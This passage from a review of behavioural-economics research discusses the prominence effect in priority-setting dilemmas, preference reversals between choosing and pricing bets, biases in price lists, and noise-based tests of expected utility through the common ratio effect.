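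Erlandsson and colleagues checked in several ways whether people understood the task. In one check, the two projects had the same side effects in a different order, so the only sensible answer was to make the projects identical, and 44 people did not. In another, one project cost 400,000 kronor and the other 600,000, and anyone who needed the cheaper project to treat more patients had probably misunderstood the question. The researchers dropped 21 people who failed this check and a similar one, and two who had left too many blanks. When matching, 88% of the remaining 940 people treated women and men as equally valuable, 6% valued women more and 6% valued men more.

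At least a month later, 150 of these people chose between projects that they had personally made equal. They were encouraged to toss a coin or throw a die if they found the projects equally attractive. Yet 85% chose the project for women. Of the 135 who had valued women and men equally, 84% chose it.

When both projects treat 100 patients, they differ only in the patients' sex, so even a slight preference for helping women is enough to settle the choice. The choice therefore doesn't show that these people secretly think women's lives are worth much more. Someone who finds treating 100 women as good as treating 101 men would round to an equal match and still choose the women. An equal match may also reflect people's views about fairness more than how much they value each group. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that valuing everyone equally is the easiest answer to defend when it is available,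 and that once people have to choose, helping the women is easier to defend than helping the men.

The layout of the questionnaire may also have favoured the project for women, which always came first. When participants chose between two identical projects, 61% took the first. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 605 Americans, in which the choices came straight after the matching and the projects and dilemmas appeared in random order. Choices between the identical projects then split about evenly, and 82% of participants still chose the project for women. A large share of participants, 170 people, failed the checks and were excluded, but the results for the other 435 were mostly close to the Swedish ones.

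The other dilemmas are better evidence of a prominence effect, because many participants had matched unequal numbers. Suppose someone says that treating 150 adults would be as good as treating 100 children. She already values children more, and the 50 extra adults are supposed to make up for it. If she chooses at random between those two projects, she should pick the children half the time. In the American study, 83% of such people chose the children. The results for all seven dilemmas were:

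| Group that the researchers expected people to favour | Valued both groups equally in matching | Of these, chose the expected group | Valued the expected group more in matching, and still chose it when it had fewer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, over adults | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Women, over men | 95% | 82% | 60% (only 15 people) |
| Runners and dieters, over smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 73% |
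| Americans, over Germans | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Existing patients, over future ones | 15% | 98% | 82% |
| Patients with no risk of a deadly side effect, over those with a small risk | 26% | 97% | 59% |
| Patients who would certainly die untreated, over those with a 30% chance | 15% | 52% | 37% |

The last row is an exception. Treatment raised both groups' chances of survival by 40 percentage points, and the researchers expected people to favour patients who would certainly die without it. In both studies, most people had valued these patients less when they matched. The Swedes then chose to help them 79% of the time, and the Americans 46%. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that, while matching, people disliked a treatment that would still leave most patients dead, and that this reaction had faded for the Swedes a month later. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two samples also differed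 in other ways.

For most of the dilemmas, the preference for the expected group was about as strong when people chose a month after matching as when they chose a few minutes after. Participants who remembered their earlier answers therefore don't seem to have tried harder to treat the projects as equal.

Professional experience doesn't remove the effect either. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* describes experiments with 1,348 people, some from the Swedish public and others international experts in deciding which treatments a health service should fund. Participants first made treatments equally attractive to them by trading a lower health risk against a lower cost. When they then chose between these treatments, the public took the one with the lower health risk 92% of the time, and the experts 84%.

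The old objection that matching gives the wrong answer applies here too. Erlandsson and colleagues point out that participants may have started from the 100 patients printed next to the blank and adjusted too little. Someone who thinks 100 children are as good as 200 adults might start at 100 and stop at 150, because 150 already seems like a lot. She would then choose the children over 150 adults because she prefers that option, not to break a tie. The researchers suggest finding the indifference point through a series of choices instead, or telling people to assume that two projects are equal, as Slovic did. They expect the same pattern with either method, but they didn't test this.

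This affects anyone who uses an equated pair as a neutral starting point. Suppose an experimenter uses matching to find the rent at which each of 100 subjects is indifferent between the two flats. She then warns them all about crowded trains on Flat 2's line, and 60 of them choose Flat 2. If she assumes that they would otherwise have split evenly, she will conclude that the warning made Flat 2 more popular. But if 78 would have chosen Flat 2 without the warning because of its shorter commute, the warning put off 18 people. She can measure the warning's effect by giving it to only half of the subjects, or she can first adjust the rent until unwarned subjects choose each flat half the time.

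## Checking indifference values against choices

An experimenter can check a subject's indifference value by offering her a choice between options that the value implies are not equally good. If she says that a 50% chance of $30 is worth $12 to her, she should take $14 for sure over the gamble. If she takes the gamble instead, she may have made a mistake, or the two questions may have brought out different preferences. Procedure invariance implies that both questions should bring out the same preferences, so experimenters can test it by comparing the answers. Psychologists began doing this with gambles around 1970.

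### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the likely bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94. Their earlier work suggested that people choose between bets mainly by the probabilities but set prices mainly by the amounts of money. They therefore predicted that many people would choose the likely bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. This pattern is now called a preference reversal.

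In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The bets were imaginary. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

A second experiment asked for buying prices instead. In a third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and set their selling prices under the BDM rule. The experimenter asked each question three times, reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one, and counted only that answer. The percentages below are shares of all the pairs that subjects judged:

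| | Selling prices, imaginary | Buying prices, imaginary | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose the likely bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Priced the likely bet higher | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher | 3% | 13% | 5% |

Sellers in the first experiment asked an average of $3.56 more than the long shots' average payoff, while buyers in the second offered 4 cents less. Much of the effect in the first experiment therefore came from overpricing long shots.

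A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows a reversal in one student. All three times, he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, each with a small loss otherwise. Yet he priced the likely bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. A trader could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the likely bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and own no bet, and the trader could start again.

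Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the real-money experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons in Las Vegas made the same reversals, both for bets that made money on average and for bets that lost it.

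In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They used six pairs of bets, and in their first experiment they paid one group according to its decisions but not another. Reversals were more common in the group whose pay depended on its decisions, whereas they should have been less common there if they came from carelessness about imaginary money. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals also survived the other changes of method that Grether and Plott tried.

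### The same gap in price lists

A subject who fills in a price list makes choices instead of naming a number, but those choices can still differ from the ones she makes outside the list. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested this on 571 online workers. Some chose once between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. Others saw the same choice as the eleventh line of a 26-line list, in which the chance of $4 fell from 100% to 50%. Of those who saw the choice outside a list, 23% took the gamble, compared with 45% of those who saw it in the list.

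Freeman and colleagues blame the payment rule, which pays out one randomly chosen line. For example, a subject who especially likes certainty might face a list of two lines and, on one of them, prefer a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3. That line has a 50% chance of being paid out, so her choice there gives her a 5% chance of getting nothing. Choosing the sure $3 on the other line then no longer guarantees her a payment, so it appeals to her less.

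If this is right, the list should matter less when neither option is certain. Freeman and colleagues halved all the chances, so that people chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. The 40% chance of $4 was chosen by 30% of people outside a list and 38% within one, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller gap fits their explanation, but only about 80 people made each choice outside a list, so the difference between the 22-point gap and this 8-point gap could also be due to chance.

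### Constructed preferences or a biased instrument

Researchers usually explain these gaps in one of two ways. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, most researchers who study preference reversals conclude that people have no stable preferences and construct them when asked. If so, an indifference value describes how a person answers a particular question, and we have no reason to expect it to predict her choices. Researchers who study price lists tend to conclude that people do have stable preferences but that one of the methods measures them badly. Freeman and colleagues take this view and call a single choice between two options the "gold standard", so they attribute the error to the list.

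Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment gives some support to the idea that preferences are constructed. They used 49 pairs of bets, which let them see which features of a bet went with which answers. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the likely bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes had almost no relation to what people chose (−0.03). Losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the likely bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the bigger possible loss, and 34% of the time when it had the smaller one.

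Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards. That starting point is nearly right for a 99% chance of $4, but for a 33% chance of $16 she has to come down a long way, and she stops too soon. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, explain reversals by scale compatibility. A price is in money, so the prizes count for more in pricing than in choosing. They give the same explanation for a similar reversal in choices about time.

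Scale compatibility predicts that the bias should reverse if people answer in probabilities. Pinto-Prades and colleagues describe an experiment by Butler and Loomes in which subjects stated what chance of a large prize would be as good as each bet. As predicted, they valued the bet more likely to win more highly than their choices implied. An experimenter therefore can't remove the bias just by asking for probabilities instead of money.

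Imprecise preferences could also explain this result. Suppose a subject is indifferent between an 80% chance of €20 (the likely bet) and a 20% chance of €90 (the long shot), but has only a rough idea of what each is worth. No sensible price for the likely bet can exceed €20, but a price for the long shot could be as high as €90, so her range of plausible prices is wider for the long shot. In an illustration by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, the ranges are €10 to €16 for the likely bet and €12 to €30 for the long shot. If she picked a price at random from each range, she would price the long shot higher about 93% of the time, even though she is indifferent between the bets.

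When she gives her answer as a chance of winning €120, a sensible answer can be anything up to 80% for the likely bet but must be below 20% for the long shot. The likely bet now has the wider range, so she will usually value it more highly.

Hiding the search from subjects reduced the rate of reversals in the experiment by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, which suggests that some of the gap between indifference values and choices comes from the elicitation method. Some reversals remained, which a researcher could attribute to constructed preferences or to mistakes.

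### One preference measured with two kinds of error

O'Donoghue and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between choices and valuations doesn't by itself show that preferences are unstable or that an instrument is biased. They assume that each person has one stable value for a gamble, and that her choices and stated values are both noisy. If the error is as likely to be too high as too low, a person who truly values a gamble at less than $14 will choose $14 over it more than half the time, and will also state a value below $14 more than half the time. But the two rates can differ, because her answers may be noisier in one task than in the other.

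Suppose that 60% of people prefer the $14 and choose it 90% of the time, but their valuations are so erratic that they value the gamble below $14 only 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer the gamble and have the same error rates as the first group on each task.

| | Share of people | Choose the $14 | Value the gamble below $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the $14 | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Prefer the gamble | 40% | 10% | 10% |
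| Everyone | 100% | 58% | 37% |

Most people choose the $14 over the gamble, but most people also value the gamble above $14. Nobody's preference has changed, although this looks like a preference reversal.

These figures are extreme, however. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first group's errors would have to be about ten times as large in valuing as in choosing. Evidence from O'Donoghue and colleagues suggests that choosing is the noisier task, with answers that vary about twice as much.

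Noisier choices can produce the usual gap too, because random errors move the proportion of people who favour an option towards one half, and larger errors move it further. Suppose 80% of people prefer the gamble, and errors are twice as large in choosing as in valuing. If people who prefer the gamble mistakenly value it below $14 10% of the time, they mistakenly choose the $14 about 26% of the time. The other 20% make mistakes at the same rates in the opposite direction. Then 26% of people value the gamble below $14, but 36% choose the $14, so people look more cautious when they choose. If 80% preferred the $14 instead, 74% would value the gamble below $14 and 64% would choose the $14, so people would look less cautious when they choose.

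Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tested whether unreliable answers alone could explain their results. They assumed each task had a fixed error rate, the same for everybody, and found that no such rates fitted their data. O'Donoghue and colleagues let the chance of a mistake depend on how close in value the two options are to each person, which allows many more patterns of answers.

Even so, noise is a strained explanation of Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. For noise to explain why 88% of prices favoured the long shot while choices split 51 to 49, most students would have had to prefer the long shot but choose almost at random. Yet 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight", and the preferences reported by students who reversed were as strong as those reported by students who did not. The student in the transcript chose the likely bet three times out of three.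 If he had preferred the long shot, the chance of this would have been less than one in eight, unless he was repeating himself to be consistent.

### Testing older and newer experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to two collections of experiments. The older collection has 323 experiments, almost all from research on preference reversals, with nine comparing single choices with price lists. The newer one has 424, from two studies in which McGranaghan and colleagues collected choices and valuations from the same people for other purposes. The share of people favouring the safer option was higher in choices than in valuations in 72% of the older experiments and 80% of the newer ones.

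The usual test asks whether the two shares are equal. Equality follows from stable preferences only if choices and valuations are equally noisy. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out what stable preferences would allow under weaker assumptions, and then counted the experiments that fell outside those limits by more than chance would explain:

| Assumed about noise and people | What stable preferences then rule out | Older experiments that fail | Newer experiments that fail |
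|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations are equally noisy | Choices that favour the safer option more than valuations do | 56% | 56% |
| Errors are as likely to be too high as too low | Shares more than 50 points apart | 3% | None |
| Errors are also unrelated to what a person prefers | Slightly more combinations | 9% | 0.5% |
| People's true values are also spread evenly around the average | One share above half and the other below | 20% | 12% |

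So even on the strictest of the new tests, between 80% and 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences. The main result of Freeman and colleagues is also compatible with them, because a majority of people took the sure $3 both in a single choice (77%) and in the list (55%). But noise could explain the gap between those figures only if the list was the noisier task, and estimates from the newer experiments suggest the opposite.

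An experiment can also fail a test when preferences are stable. With 200 participants, the example with 58% and 37% would fail the strictest test because the two shares are on opposite sides of one half. The example violates the assumption that errors are unrelated to preferences, since only the people who prefer the $14 are erratic at valuing.

Passing these tests is weak evidence for stability. The loosest test can't detect a problem even if 80% of people choose the safer option and only 35% value it more highly. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on these two shares have little power, and they recommend collecting both a choice and a valuation from each person.

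### Comparing each person's choice with their own valuation

If preferences are stable, the average valuation should also predict what most people choose. If a group values a gamble at $12 on average, most people should choose $14 over the gamble and the gamble over $10. This assumes that people's true values are spread evenly around the average and that errors are unrelated to those values. The newer experiments fit the prediction well. People chose the safer option 65% of the time when it was better than the average indifference point, and 36% of the time when it was worse.

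O'Donoghue and colleagues show that even people with stable preferences usually won't split their choices evenly between a gamble and the value they stated for it. Suppose the average person values the gamble at $12, one subject says $20, and half of the variance in people's stated values is error. The best guess for her true value is then $16, so if the experimenter offers her $20 or the gamble, she will probably take the $20. For someone who says $4, the best guess is $8, so that person will probably choose the gamble over $4.

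In experiments on equated pairs, a subject's choice may be correcting an error in her earlier answer. Such errors don't explain why Slovic's subjects favoured the more important attribute. Those subjects chose between options they had matched themselves, and errors that are equally likely in both directions should mostly cancel across a group.

The newer experiments include 3,280 cases in which the offer was within one row of the subject's switch point on the price list. When the safer option was better than the average valuation required, people chose it 63% of the time, as the theory predicts. When it was worse, the theory predicts that they would choose it less than half the time, but they chose it 55% of the time. This prediction needs more assumptions than the others. It assumes that people's true values cluster around the average and that the errors in the two tasks are independent.

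The most powerful test adds the assumption that true values and both kinds of error follow normal distributions. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided the newer data into 84 groupings. In each, people answered one valuation question, and each person also made a choice involving one of four or six offers. The researchers used these answers to estimate the average value implied by people's choices and the average implied by their valuations. If preferences are stable, the two averages should be equal. They differed significantly in 65 groupings by one method of estimation and 69 by another, or about 80%.

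But the differences had no consistent direction. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in 54% of the groupings by one method and 48% by the other. The pattern depended on the options:

- When people compared a sure sum with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in choosing, by an average of about $2 in expected winnings.
- When the gamble had three possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuing, by about $1.60 or $3.30 depending on the method.
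- When they compared two gambles with two outcomes each, neither task made them consistently more cautious.

An experimenter therefore can't make valuations agree with choices by subtracting a fixed allowance for risk.

Some of the 84 results may reflect the assumptions rather than the preferences. A normal distribution requires values to be spread evenly around the mean, but the median stated value was $2.77 above it. The groupings also come from price lists that equated two options directly, whereas people in the classic experiments named a separate price for each bet. The lack of a consistent direction in the new data doesn't show that sellers have stopped overpricing long shots.

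### Errors that push answers one way

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that both tasks are right on average, so errors add noise but no bias. Bouchouicha and colleagues (2026) and Shubatt and Yang (2026) drop this assumption but still treat preferences as stable. The first paper studies choices presented one at a time or in a list, and the second studies different kinds of valuation task. Both propose that people perceive value imprecisely, as in the model by Khaw and colleagues, and that each procedure turns this imprecision into a different bias. Both report experiments in which the inconsistencies follow the predicted pattern.

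For example, suppose a gamble is worth $10 to a subject, but she has only a vague impression of its value. If she sees a list of amounts from $0 to $40, she might sensibly adjust her estimate towards the middle and switch at $14. In a single choice between the gamble and $12, there is no list to pull her estimate up, so she takes the $12. Her two answers conflict even though her preference hasn't changed. The imprecise prices for likely bets and long shots work in a similar way, because the range of sensible answers pushes the errors in one direction.

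Repeating the questions would help separate these explanations. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the average of a subject's answers will tend to be closer to her true value than a single answer, and it should agree with the option she chooses most often. If the list biases her answers upward, their average will still be too high after 20 repeats. The experimenter could then lower the top of the list from $40 to $20 and see whether the valuations fall.

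## Testing expected utility with indifference values

Many methods for recovering utilities from indifference points assume expected utility, but experimenters can also use indifference points to test that theory. The test researchers have debated most in recent years concerns the common ratio effect, which the economist Maurice Allais proposed as a thought experiment in 1953.

### The common ratio effect

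Kahneman and Tversky's version, from 1979, consists of two choices:

- $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000

The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by a quarter. In the first, 80% of subjects took the sure $3,000, but in the second, 65% took the chance of $4,000.

Expected utility doesn't allow a person's preference to flip in this way. Suppose she prefers £*x* for sure to a chance *p* of £*y*. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, this means that

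*u*(*x*) > *p* × *u*(*y*)

If we multiply both probabilities by the same number, *r*, her preference depends on whether *r* × *u*(*x*) is more than *r* × *p* × *u*(*y*). The *r* cancels, so she should still prefer the chance of £*x*, whatever her utility function is.

Prospect theory allows the flip because it assumes that people distort probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's median weights for gains, an 80% chance gets 61% of the weight of a certainty, but a 20% chance gets 90% of the weight of a 25% chance. Scaling down the probabilities therefore makes the larger prize relatively more attractive.

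### How noise produces the same pattern

Decision noise can make someone who follows expected utility appear to have the common ratio effect. Suppose a subject values money linearly and chooses between £27 for sure and an 80% chance of £30. The gamble is worth £24 to her, so she prefers the £27 by £3. But her choices are noisy, and she takes the safer option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−difference/1.5))

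where the difference is how much more the safer option is worth to her. For a difference of £3 this is 88%. With *r* at 0.25, she chooses between a 25% chance of £27 and a 20% chance of £30, which are worth £6.75 and £6. The difference is now only 75p, so she takes the safer option 62% of the time.

| Sure sum | Takes it over an 80% chance of £30 | Takes a 25% chance of it over a 20% chance of £30 |
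|---|---|---|
| £27 | 88% | 62% |
| £24 | 50% | 50% |
| £21 | 12% | 38% |

If she answers both questions many times with independent errors, she shows the common ratio pattern in 33% of pairs of answers and the opposite pattern in 7%. An experimenter who treated each answer as her true preference would conclude that she violates expected utility. If the sure sum were £21, the experimenter would conclude that scaling down the probabilities makes her more cautious, which is the reverse of the common ratio pattern.

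At £24 the distortion vanishes. She is exactly indifferent, and a quarter of no difference is still no difference.

The example assumes that the noise stays the same size when the probabilities shrink. If the noise also shrank to a quarter, from 1.5 to 0.375, she would take the safer option 88% of the time in both choices. How noise changes with the probabilities is therefore central to the dispute.

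### Comparing valuations instead of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing indifference points instead of choices. The experimenter asks what sum for sure is as good as an 80% chance of £30. Separately, she asks what sum, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of £30. Under expected utility the two answers should be the same, because both sums satisfy *u*(sum) = 0.8 × *u*(£30).

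Someone with a real common ratio preference gives a higher sum when the probabilities are small. Suppose she answers £20 to the first question and £22 to the second. She would choose £21 for sure over an 80% chance of £30, but she would choose a 20% chance of £30 over a 25% chance of £21.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022, draft appendix) ran this experiment online with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. The chance of winning *p* was 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90%, and each participant had an *r* of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Participants filled in price lists, some with the prize fixed at $30 and the smaller sum varying, and others with the smaller sum fixed and the prize varying. This produced 30 comparisons, 15 of each kind.

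Researchers can test the pairs of valuations in two ways. The mean test checks whether the average valuation is the same in both tasks. The sign test checks whether people whose two valuations differ are equally likely to give the higher one in either task. By the sign test, 5 of the 30 comparisons showed a significant common ratio preference, 11 showed a significant reverse preference, and 14 showed neither.

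The averages also differed from what prospect theory predicted. The researchers fitted the theory to the valuations of ordinary gambles against sure sums, then used it to predict the valuations with scaled-down probabilities. It predicted that these would be $3.15 to $8.63 higher, depending on the probabilities, but they ranged from $2.05 lower to $1 higher.

### What the mean and sign tests assume

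The mean test is valid if noise adds an error to the subject's valuation in pounds and that error averages zero in each task. If the noise affects utility instead, the test can give the wrong result.

Suppose a subject's utility for money is its square root. A 40% chance of £100 then has an expected utility of 4, so its true value to her is £16. Noise makes her judge its utility as 3.5 or 4.5, equally often, so she values it at £12.25 or £20.25, an average of £16.25. If the probabilities are multiplied by a quarter, she instead names the sum that makes a 25% chance of it as good as a 10% chance of £100. The gamble's expected utility is now 1, so the same error of 0.5 is four times as large relative to it. She judges the utility as 0.5 or 1.5 and names £4 or £36, an average of £20. Her true preferences follow expected utility, but the mean test shows a common ratio preference of £3.75.

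The sign test still works in this case. If the errors in the two tasks are independent, the valuation with scaled-down probabilities is higher exactly half the time.

McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out this bias themselves. For someone whose utility flattens out as money increases, equal noise in both tasks makes the mean test more likely to show a common ratio preference, so the bias can't explain why they didn't find one. To hide such a preference, the bias would have to go the other way, which would require less noise when the probabilities are scaled down, but their later work found more.

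The sign test instead requires each pair of errors to be as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed. For example, being £2 too high in one task and £1 too low in the other must be as likely as being £2 too low in the first and £1 too high in the second.

Here is a case that breaks the rule. A subject's true value is £20 in both tasks, and in each she says £19, £20 or £21 equally often. But her answers are linked:

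| With a sure sum | With scaled-down probabilities |
|---|---|
| £19 | £20 |
| £20 | £21 |
| £21 | £19 |

Both valuations average £20, but the one with scaled-down probabilities is higher two-thirds of the time. The sign test would therefore indicate a common ratio preference that she doesn't have.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that this problem is general. With suitable errors, each symmetric around zero, the share of people who give the higher valuation in either task can take any value. Similarly, for any two positive averages in the mean test, there is a utility function and a pattern of noise that would make someone who follows expected utility give those averages.

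The result about the mean test is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the proof allows valuations far above the prize. With square-root utility, for example, the noise that raises the average most would make a subject value an 80% chance of £30 at nearly £77 half the time and at almost nothing the rest of the time. In the 2024 experiment, the price lists for a $30 prize stopped at about $30. If a subject with this utility function never valued the gamble above £30, symmetric errors in utility could raise her average valuation by at most £1.20. That is too small to hide the differences prospect theory predicted, but about as large as several of the differences the researchers found.

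### Choosing an option more than half the time

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose going back to choices, but with a weaker test. They say a person prefers an option if she chooses it more than half the time. Expected utility then requires only that if she chooses the sure £*x* more than half the time, she also chooses the scaled-down chance of £*x* more than half the time.

The subject in the table above passes this test at every sum. At £27 she takes the safer option 88% and 62% of the time, both above half, and at £21 she takes it 12% and 38% of the time, both below half. Shrinking the difference between two options moves her choices towards 50% but never past it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this holds for a wide range of models of noise, including ones in which both valuation tests are biased. Kahneman and Tversky's result fails the test, because 80% chose the $3,000 when it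 was certain but only 35% did when the probabilities were scaled down.

They also defend the traditional comparison, which looks only for a difference between the two percentages. This comparison is biased if noise adds an error to the value of each gamble, but they think that is a poor model of a person who follows expected utility. Under that model, the subject in the example would choose a 25% chance of £27 over a 25% chance of £30 on 38% of occasions, although the second is plainly better.

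Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a different model in 2006. In it, the utility of each sum of money varies from one occasion to the next, but on each occasion the person follows expected utility exactly. Scaling down the probabilities then does not change which option the person prefers on any given occasion, so the two percentages should be equal, and any difference beyond chance is evidence against expected utility. But the model also implies that a subject is equally erratic in both choices, and McGranaghan and colleagues found more noise in choices with scaled-down probabilities.

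The "more than half" test is robust for one person, but most experiments ask each person once and report group percentages. Suppose everyone in a group follows expected utility, with the same noise as before and an *r* of 0.25. Suppose also that 60% of them prefer the sure sum by 3 units of utility and 40% prefer the gamble by 9.

| | Share of the group | Take the sure sum | Take the scaled-down chance of it |
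|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the sure sum by 3 | 60% | 88% | 62% |
| Prefer the gamble by 9 | 40% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53% | 45% |

The group's share crosses one half, although no individual's does. Shares of 80% and 35% are much harder to produce in this way than shares of 53% and 45%, so the size of the gap matters as well as which side of one half each share falls on. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that data from a group are useful only if its members share some preferences.

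An experimenter could allow for mixed groups by rejecting expected utility only when no mixture of people and errors could produce the percentages. McGranaghan and colleagues worked out which percentages would justify rejection, assuming that nobody chooses the option she likes less more than half the time. Under that assumption, even 75% taking the sure sum and 25% taking the scaled-down chance of it would not be enough to reject expected utility. Half of the group could prefer the safer option, always taking it when it is certain but choosing at random when the probabilities are small. The other half could prefer the riskier option, always taking it when the probabilities are small but choosing at random when the alternative is certain.

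But a test this lenient almost never rejects expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by someone who follows prospect theory and has a real common ratio preference. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the lenient test rejected expected utility 3 times, and the "more than half" test rejected it 9,727 times.

### Applying the test to old and new data

The main collection of earlier experiments comes from Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, who reexamined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the "more than half" test to these designs and to the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected from their 900 participants:

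| | Common ratio effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|
| 143 earlier designs | 41% | 7% |
| 2024 data | 10% | 10% |

The earlier designs favour the effect by about six to one, while the 2024 data show no overall direction, as McGranaghan and colleagues also concluded from the valuations. The testing method can't fully explain the disagreement, because the "more than half" test gives different answers for the two sets of choices.

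The options the experimenters offered are a large part of the reason. An experimenter sees a flip only if the sum offered is between the subject's two indifference points. The subject who gave valuations of £20 and £22 flips at £21. At £15 she takes the riskier option in both choices, and at £25 she takes the safer option in both. Her preferences violate expected utility whatever sum she is offered, but her choices show this only between £20 and £22. Valuation tasks avoid this problem because they find both indifference points.

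The window is in a different place for each subject, so an experimenter who offers everybody the same sum will miss many subjects' windows. Earlier researchers dealt with this by choosing sums where a flip was likely. They mostly set the sure sum between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average winnings, and most of their subjects took it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory for all 3,645 combinations of whole-number prizes from 1 to 10 and probabilities from 10% to 90%. The common ratio effect appeared in 383 of them (10.5%). In all 383, the smaller prize was within 20% of the gamble's average winnings.

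That figure is close to the 10% in the 2024 data, so a real preference could easily look rare in an experiment with widely spread prizes. But the simulated person never showed the reverse effect, while the participants showed it as often as the effect itself. The choice of prizes can explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found the effect less often than earlier researchers. It can explain the reverse effects only if some people really do become more cautious when probabilities shrink, or if the percentages reflect noise in mixed groups.

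### Choices by the same people

McGranaghan and colleagues also had participants make choices, to test whether noise could explain the earlier results. The common ratio pattern became more frequent relative to its reverse as the sum on offer rose compared with participants' valuations, as the noise account predicts. In one set of choices, participants could take a sum for sure or a 90% chance of $30, with an *r* of 0.2. The share showing the common ratio pattern exceeded the share showing the reverse by 3 percentage points when the sum was $10, by 6 at $14, by 10 at $18 and by 28 at $22.

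But noise should also make the reverse pattern more common than the common ratio pattern when the sum on offer is well below what the gamble is worth to people, as in the £21 row of the first table. The results in the 2022 appendix don't fit this when the chance of winning was 80% or 90%. At those chances, 18 groups of participants had an offer at least $2 below their average valuation, and the common ratio pattern was more common in 17 of them. In many of these groups, the difference between the two patterns is small enough to be chance, but 17 out of 18 is hard to explain by chance.

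These participants' choices therefore showed some common ratio effect, while their valuations mostly didn't. The reanalysis by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues found a similar gap for simple gambles. People may have an extra liking for certainty that appears only when they choose, in which case the choices show a real violation of expected utility that price lists don't detect. But if the choices are biased towards the sure sum for some other reason, the valuations are better evidence. Neither test can settle which explanation is correct, because interpreting either one requires assuming that its kind of question brings out the right preference.

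### Repeating each choice

An experimenter can avoid the problem of mixed groups by asking each person the same question many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students at the University of Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times, in mixed order, and recorded how long every answer took. One choice was between 16 francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21 francs. Its scaled-down version divides both probabilities by four, giving a choice between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21 francs.

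Counting choices isn't quite enough to show which option someone prefers, because lopsided noise can make her usually choose the one she likes less. She might lean slightly towards the sure sum on most occasions and very strongly towards the gamble on a few. If the strong leanings outweigh the slight ones, she prefers the gamble on average but usually chooses the sure sum.

Response times help to detect this, because people answer faster when they feel a large difference between the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a person prefers the sure sum only if, for every time limit, she chose it within that limit at least as often as she chose the gamble. Suppose a student takes the sure sum in 8 of 11 trials. If her three fastest answers were all for the gamble, the experimenter draws no conclusion. If she instead met the condition at every time limit, she prefers the sure sum,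 whatever her utility function and the shape of the noise, provided that the noise averages zero.

The method gave a verdict in almost 90% of cases. There were three pairs of choices that tested the common ratio effect. Among the students with a verdict on both choices in a pair, who numbered between 94 and 97, the percentages who preferred the riskier option were:

| | Against a sure sum | With scaled-down probabilities |
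|---|---|---|
| First pair | 9% | 61% |
| Second pair | 12% | 65% |
| Third pair | 14% | 52% |

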